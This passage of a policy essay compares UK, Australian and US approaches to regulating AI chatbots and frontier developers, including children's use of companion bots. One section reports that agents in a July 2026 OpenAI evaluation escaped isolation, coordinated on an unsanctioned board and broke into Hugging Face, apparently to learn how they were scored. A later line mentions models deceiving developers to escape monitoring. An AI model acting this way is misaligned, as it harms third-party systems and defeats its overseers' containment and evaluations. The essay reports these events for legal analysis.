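Lauro Fava, a technology lawyer, raised a different objection in Pinsent Masons' *'Tailored rules' for AI chatbots 'would add to Online Safety Act complexity'*. He argued that chatbots would probably need their own rules, which would complicate an Act that is already too prescriptive. The takedown duty illustrates his point. A platform can limit the damage from an illegal post by deleting it before many people see it, but when a chatbot writes something illegal, its only reader sees it before anyone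 can take it down. Useful duties would have to cover training, testing and what the chatbot does as a conversation becomes dangerous. Fava would prefer laws that set objectives and let companies decide how to meet them, which is close to the general duty that Parliament declined to enact.

The government agreed that chatbots need tailored duties and gave this as a reason for using regulations. Its *Delegated powers memorandum* (2026), from the Home Office and two other departments, says that ministers did not yet have the evidence to decide which duties would work. They wanted to consult first, and a power to make regulations would then let them act without waiting for another suitable bill. The memorandum also calls the power predictable, because the new duties would resemble existing ones.

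Kidron replied that this gave one minister the power to rewrite an Act that Parliament had debated for years. Both Houses must approve the regulations, but they cannot amend them and very rarely reject any. Kidron also reported that officials intended to narrow the scope later and could not guarantee that the final rules would cover generative AI or search.

The case for regulations rested largely on speed, but ministers do not appear to have laid any under section 216A by early December 2026. Unless they lay a draft before 31 December, section 249 requires them to report their progress to Parliament by that date.

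### Children and legal harm

Most children in the UK use chatbots, according to Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (24 November 2026). Telecompaper reported in *Young people leading use of AI chatbots in UK* that 64% of adults use them, and that 35% of the children who use chatbots do so every day. The research included a survey of 2,004 children aged 8 to 17 in August and September. Of those who used chatbots, 53% had used them for schoolwork and 9% for company or someone to talk to.

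The second figure is smaller, but if it holds nationally, it represents several hundred thousand children. It does not measure harm, since a child can enjoy talking to a fictional character without becoming attached to it. It may also miss children who ask for personal advice without thinking of it as company. *When Children Turn to AI Chatbots for More Than Homework* (2026), by the Irish online safety group Children of the Digital Age, describes a pupil who finishes a maths problem and then asks the chatbot why a friend has stopped speaking to her. If she returns every time they quarrel, she may come to rely on it instead of talking to the friend, though none of its replies contains anything illegal. Nobody yet knows how common this is or how it affects children. Ofcom's *Artificial Intimacy* (2026), a discussion paper on AI companions, also considers risks that develop over a series of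 conversations.

A duty about illegal content would not cover this kind of harm, even if ministers used all their powers under section 216A. It would also miss more obvious dangers, such as tips for hiding an eating disorder. If a user posts such tips on Pixwren, the site must keep them from children because they are primary priority content. A standalone chatbot could give a 13-year-old the same tips in private, and section 216A does not allow ministers to extend the children's duties to it.

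The Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act 2026 gives ministers a broader power over access. According to Winston Taylor, ministers can require internet services to keep children out or restrict particular features to protect children from harm, even when the harm does not come from illegal content. They could limit how long children spend on a service each day, when they can use it, or their contact with strangers. They could also bar a 15-year-old from a companion app altogether. The power is less suited to improving what a chatbot says to children who are still allowed to use it.

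The government plans to set a minimum age of 18 for "romantic companion" chatbots, which simulate sexual relationships or role-play, and to restrict similar functions for under-18s on other chatbots. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology announced this on 15 June in *Social media to be banned for under-16s in landmark government move* (2026). According to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Fact sheet* (2026), by September the first regulations on children's access were due before the end of the year, and the changes were to follow in spring 2027. That department announced on 7 December in *Childhood first* (2026) that the minimum age for social media accounts would rise to 16 from May 2027.

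An age limit for romantic AI companions would cover the written role-play that the Act's pornography rules miss. By itself, it would not change how a homework assistant responds to a lonely 13-year-old who keeps coming back to talk.

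## What would and would not carry over to AI law

A general duty of care would cover that homework assistant, because the duty does not depend on whether a service is a social network, a search engine or something new. This is the main attraction of Woods and Perrin's original proposal as a model for AI law. AI companies replace their models every few months, whereas the government took four and a half years to get from its White Paper to the Act.

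### The case for the template

The duty falls on the company that controls the design. The maker of a companion app decides whether a character remembers earlier conversations, whether it sends the first message of the day, and how it reacts when a user wants to leave. The company makes these decisions before anyone has talked to the character, so a law that requires a risk assessment before launch can influence them. Compensation awarded by a court years later comes too late to change the design for the people it harmed.

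Anika Wells, the Australian communications minister, summed up the principle of a duty of care as "If you build it, you should be responsible for its risks". The company also holds most of the evidence about those risks. A parent can try out a chatbot, but only the company knows how many 14-year-olds talk to it after midnight or what its own tests found. A regulator with Ofcom's power to demand information could get that evidence.

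These arguments support Woods and Perrin's proposed general duty better than they support the Act, which applies to named types of service and mostly to named types of content.

### Australia's law

Australia has come closest to trying the general version. Its parliament passed the Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill on 25 November 2026, by 97 votes to 43 in the lower house and 36 to 23 in the Senate, according to ABC News' *Australia passes online safety law* (2026). The eSafety Commissioner will enforce it. The duty takes effect in a year, according to Stan's *Australia passes online safety law letting users sue big tech* (2026), so there will be no results to judge before 2028.

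The Australian Government published a draft of its *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026) in September. The draft would have required companies to "ensure, so far as is reasonably practicable, a safe online environment", which is close to the wording of British workplace law. Companies would have had to weigh the likelihood and severity of a harm against the cost of preventing it and the effect on privacy. The final version requires "appropriate action" to ensure a safe environment, according to Information Age's *Digital Duty of Care could cost Big Tech billions* (2026).

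The Australian duty is less general than it sounds because the bill defines "safe". Companies must protect everyone from a list of "seriously harmful" material and conduct. The Point's *What is the Digital Duty of Care, and will it work?* (2026) mentions child sexual abuse material, deepfake nudes, and encouragement of violence, self-harm or terrorism. A second list, for children, includes pornography, bullying and the promotion of hostile attitudes towards women, and ends with an open category for anything else that may cause them serious harm. The draft would have let the minister add to both lists, but the government dropped that power after a backlash. The government also exempted journalism, entertainment, academic research and public health material.

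The September draft's list for everyone included instructions for committing a criminal offence. A chatbot could therefore breach the duty by explaining how to commit any crime, whereas British ministers can use section 216A only for priority offences and illegal content.

Chatbots would come under the Australian draft law as online services. The draft's AI category shared a weakness with the UK Act. It could miss standalone chatbots, because it covered services on which users can both generate material and share it. But a standalone chatbot would probably qualify as a "designated internet service", an older Australian category that takes in most websites and apps. The draft covered these services too, and the regulator had already written rules for generative AI under that category. The draft exempted lawful private communications "solely between consenting adults", which would not seem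 to include conversations with a chatbot.

In October the government accepted an amendment about chatbots from Kate Chaney, an independent MP. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Chatbot Emotional Intimacy Ban Bill Passes House* (2026) gives the wording as quoted by the Guardian. The amendment covers chatbot output or behaviour that "simulates emotional intimacy" and also encourages a child to depend on the chatbot instead of on other people. Both conditions must be met, although some reports describe the amendment as a ban on emotional intimacy with children. It should not cover a chatbot that comforts a boy whose dog has died and suggests he talk to his mother.

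The Greens, whose votes the government needed in the Senate, obtained higher penalties and a right to sue. The maximum fine is A$109 million or up to 5% of global revenue, which is half the British percentage. A company with A$10 billion in global revenue could therefore be fined A$500 million. Individuals and groups will be able to claim damages from a company that breaches its duty, and a separate complaints body will offer a quicker route. Taylor (2026) reports in *Digital duty of care laws* that claims could cover recognised psychological harm from addictive features or harmful content.

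Woods and Perrin deliberately left out a right to sue, and Australia will test whether they were right. Recent American cases suggest that courts can at least make large companies take notice. Information Age reports that Meta agreed to pay US$18 billion to settle claims by several states that it had targeted young users with features designed to keep them engaged. Ofcom's fines are tiny by comparison. But the states brought those claims, so the settlement is better evidence for a well-funded public enforcer than for leaving enforcement to injured users.

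### What the Australian law's critics say

Johnson and Ambrose (2026) make the most detailed case against the bill in *Comments to Australia's Senate Standing Committees on Environment and Communications*, written for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank that favours light regulation. They object most to the open category of harm to children. They argue that a company unsure what may cause "serious harm" will be overcautious, and teenagers will lose access to useful material about mental health, sexuality or eating disorders. They also consider the duty vague because no court has yet interpreted it, though less vague than some versions of a similar American bill. The opposition leader called the law "a blank check for political censorship" and promised to repeal it if his party wins the 2028 election.

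The vagueness would affect chatbots too. A company that fears being sued could program its chatbot to end the conversation whenever a child mentions self-harm, which may be the worst moment to do so. A regulator can reduce this risk by publishing guidance on how chatbots should respond. The risk is harder to reduce when people can sue, because each court may take its own view of what a good response is.

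Johnson and Ambrose add that there is very little research on whether particular design features, such as endless feeds, do harm. There is even less evidence about dependence on chatbots. Woods and Perrin would answer that a regulator should act on good reasons to expect harm and collect evidence along the way, and the power to demand information makes this more realistic. A third objection, that the law could pressure companies to weaken encryption, matters less for chatbots. A chatbot company's model usually has to process a message to answer it, so there is seldom a private conversation between two people to protect.

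Other critics think the law does too little. Academics at the University of Technology Sydney (2026) noted that the draft defined safety by harmful content and conduct, so in practice it was unlikely to cover risks to elections, media freedom or fundamental rights.

### Harm that is not content

The UK Act's duties apply to kinds of content, so they miss a dependence that develops over thousands of unobjectionable messages. Redrafting can fix this by describing a pattern of conduct, as Australia's amendment does, so that a regulator can look at the whole relationship and the design behind it.

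The new wording will be hard to apply. If a lonely child turns to a chatbot because she has no friends, the company will say that the chatbot did not replace anyone. A regulator would do better to examine the chatbot's design than to diagnose individual children. It could ask why a character tells a 12-year-old that it misses her, and whether the company tested what happens when the character stops saying so. The amendment protects only children. A recently widowed man of 70 can become just as dependent, but a law that protected him would have to allow for adults who knowingly prefer a chatbot's company.

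### Dangers nobody has found yet

A duty of care covers risks that a company knows about or ought to know about. This is fairly easy to apply to a companion app, since the main dangers are already publicly known. It is harder to apply to a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, because even its developer may not know everything it can do. Suppose that three months after release, a hobbyist connects the model to a simple script and finds that it can break into hospital booking systems. The developer could truthfully say that it had not foreseen this.

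Section 6 of the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires designers and manufacturers to carry out any research necessary to discover risks, and to deal with those they find. A similar rule for AI would keep developers from gaining by not looking for risks. The rule would still need a standard for how much research is enough. Courts usually ask what a competent firm in the same trade would have known, but a frontier developer may have no competitor that has built anything comparable. A regulator would therefore have to set minimum tests and update them often.

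Redrafting can also deal with dangerous capabilities discovered after release. In the UK Act and the Australian draft, the clearest trigger for a new risk assessment is a change to the service, but in the hospital example the developer has changed nothing. A new law could require the developer to reassess the risks whenever it or anyone else discovers a dangerous capability.

Reassessment works only if the developer can still act on what it finds. A developer can add safeguards to a model that runs on its own computers, but if it has published the model's weights (the numbers that make the model work) for anyone to download, it cannot take them back. Woods and Perrin's version of the precautionary principle lets an activity go ahead under supervision, which is too permissive when the harm would be severe and irreversible. For the most dangerous AI capabilities, the law should require something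 closer to the licences that workplace law requires for storing explosives, with someone other than the developer deciding whether a model can be released.

### Developer or deployer

Most companies that offer chatbots do not train the underlying models. Suppose Pixwren, the image-sharing app from the earlier example, adds a companion character that runs on another company's model. Pixwren writes the character's personality, decides what it remembers and checks users' ages. The model's developer may know that its safeguards weaken in very long conversations. Pixwren cannot retrain the model, and the developer may not know that most of the character's users are teenagers.

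A British-style duty would fall only on Pixwren, because it provides the service. The Australian draft was a little wider, because it also made anyone "in a position to exercise day-to-day control" of the service responsible. That wording might cover a developer that can change the model overnight, though this is not an obvious reading.

Section 6 of the 1974 Act makes each firm in the supply chain responsible for matters within its control, and requires it to pass on the information an employer needs to use the article safely. An AI law could divide the duty in the same way, making the developer responsible for training and testing, and Pixwren for the character and its audience. The developer would have to tell Pixwren about known weaknesses, and Pixwren would have to report serious incidents back. Firms would still dispute who was at fault, as they do on building sites, but Parliament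 would not need a different kind of law.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was evaluating the cybersecurity skills of its AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own. During the evaluation, agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The agents seem mainly to have been trying to find out how OpenAI scored the evaluation.

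The Online Safety Act's duties would not have applied. OpenAI was not offering these agents to the public, Hugging Face was not their user, and the damage came from an intrusion rather than anything a person might see. The Australian draft has the same limit, because it requires a company to assess the risk that its "service" poses. Section 216A would not help either, because it extends duties to internet services, and an internal evaluation is not an internet service.

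The older duty in section 3 of the 1974 Act does not have this fault. It governs how an employer conducts its business, so a chemical works owes a duty to its neighbours before it has sold anything. But the section protects only health and safety, so it would not cover the theft of a file, which injures nobody. An equivalent for AI would have to protect computer systems as well, and start when a developer begins training or testing a model. It would require secure isolation, monitoring of agents, and a reliable way to stop them. One could call this a duty of care, but it would use almost none of the Online Safety Act's machinery and the regulator would need quite different expertise, so a separate law on AI development would be simpler.

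California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. If the court agrees, it could define what a careful laboratory should have done, but only after the attack and for the facts of one case.

### People who never used the product

A duty owed only to users of an AI tool would miss people harmed by what others do with it. A woman whose colleague makes a fake nude of her may never have used the image generator, and a pensioner who pays a fraudster because the voice on the telephone sounds like her grandson may never have used the voice-cloning tool.

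This is the easiest fault to fix. Woods and Perrin's proposal already protected people outside the service, and the Australian draft protects "persons in Australia" from harmful material, whether or not a user of the service experiences it. Getting compensation is harder, because the pensioner would have to find out which company's tool the fraudster used, and the fraudster is unlikely to reveal it. A regulator can ask every company that sells voice cloning what it does to prevent impersonation, without tracing the call.

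National borders are a further problem, however the law defines the victim. An experiment in California can damage a hospital's computers in Leeds, and British regulators already struggle to collect fines from overseas companies.

### Other kinds of law

American states have begun by regulating AI developers instead of services. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, require the largest frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents. Developers must report an incident within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York, according to The Paypers' article on the New York law.

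Product-style testing is stricter than a duty of care. British patients cannot normally buy a new medicine until the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency has assessed the evidence and licensed it, and an AI law could treat new models the same way.

The UK's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, introduced in November 2025, focuses on the computer systems the country depends on. As introduced, it covers operators of essential services, data centres and firms that manage other companies' IT. Ministers could use two of its powers for AI. One lets them bring further essential activities under the regime by regulation, and the other lets them direct regulated companies when national security is at risk.

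| Law | Who owes what | To whom | From when | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK Online Safety Act | Providers of user-to-user and search services assess and reduce risks from illegal content and content harmful to children | Mainly users, especially children | When the service operates in the UK, with a new assessment before significant changes | Ofcom |
| Australia's digital duty of care | Online services, including chatbots, take appropriate action against listed harms | People in Australia, with extra protection for children | About a year after the law passed, for services on offer | eSafety Commissioner, and people who sue |
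| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | The largest frontier developers publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents | The public and the state | During development as well as after release | State authorities, chiefly the attorneys general |
| Product-style testing | The developer proves that a model meets a safety standard | Anyone the model might harm | Before release | A licensing body |
| Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, as introduced | Regulated companies secure their systems, report serious incidents and obey ministers' directions | Customers and the public who depend on those systems | While the systems are running | Sector regulators and ministers |

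SB 53 covers some of what the duty of care misses. It applies to a developer's internal use of its models, and the largest developers must send California summaries of their assessments of the catastrophic risks from that use. But it sets no general safety standard. A developer must follow its own framework, so one with an undemanding framework can comply without being especially careful. Under a duty of care, a regulator could find that developer's precautions inadequate. SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident is also narrow. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, although a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring can count without causing either. It is doubtful whether the Hugging Face break-in would qualify.

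The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would mostly protect the targets of such an attack. It would make regulated data centres harder to break into and require them to report serious incidents quickly. It would not make a laboratory contain its agents unless ministers first brought AI development under the regime. Even then, it would not address companion chatbots, because it concerns the security of computer systems.

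Testing before release works well for severe, measurable dangers, such as a model's ability to attack computer networks, but poorly for emotional dependence, which takes months to develop and varies from person to person. Requiring such tests would also increase the need for rules about laboratories. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their abilities, and a law that required more tests like it without requiring secure isolation would create more opportunities for the same accident.
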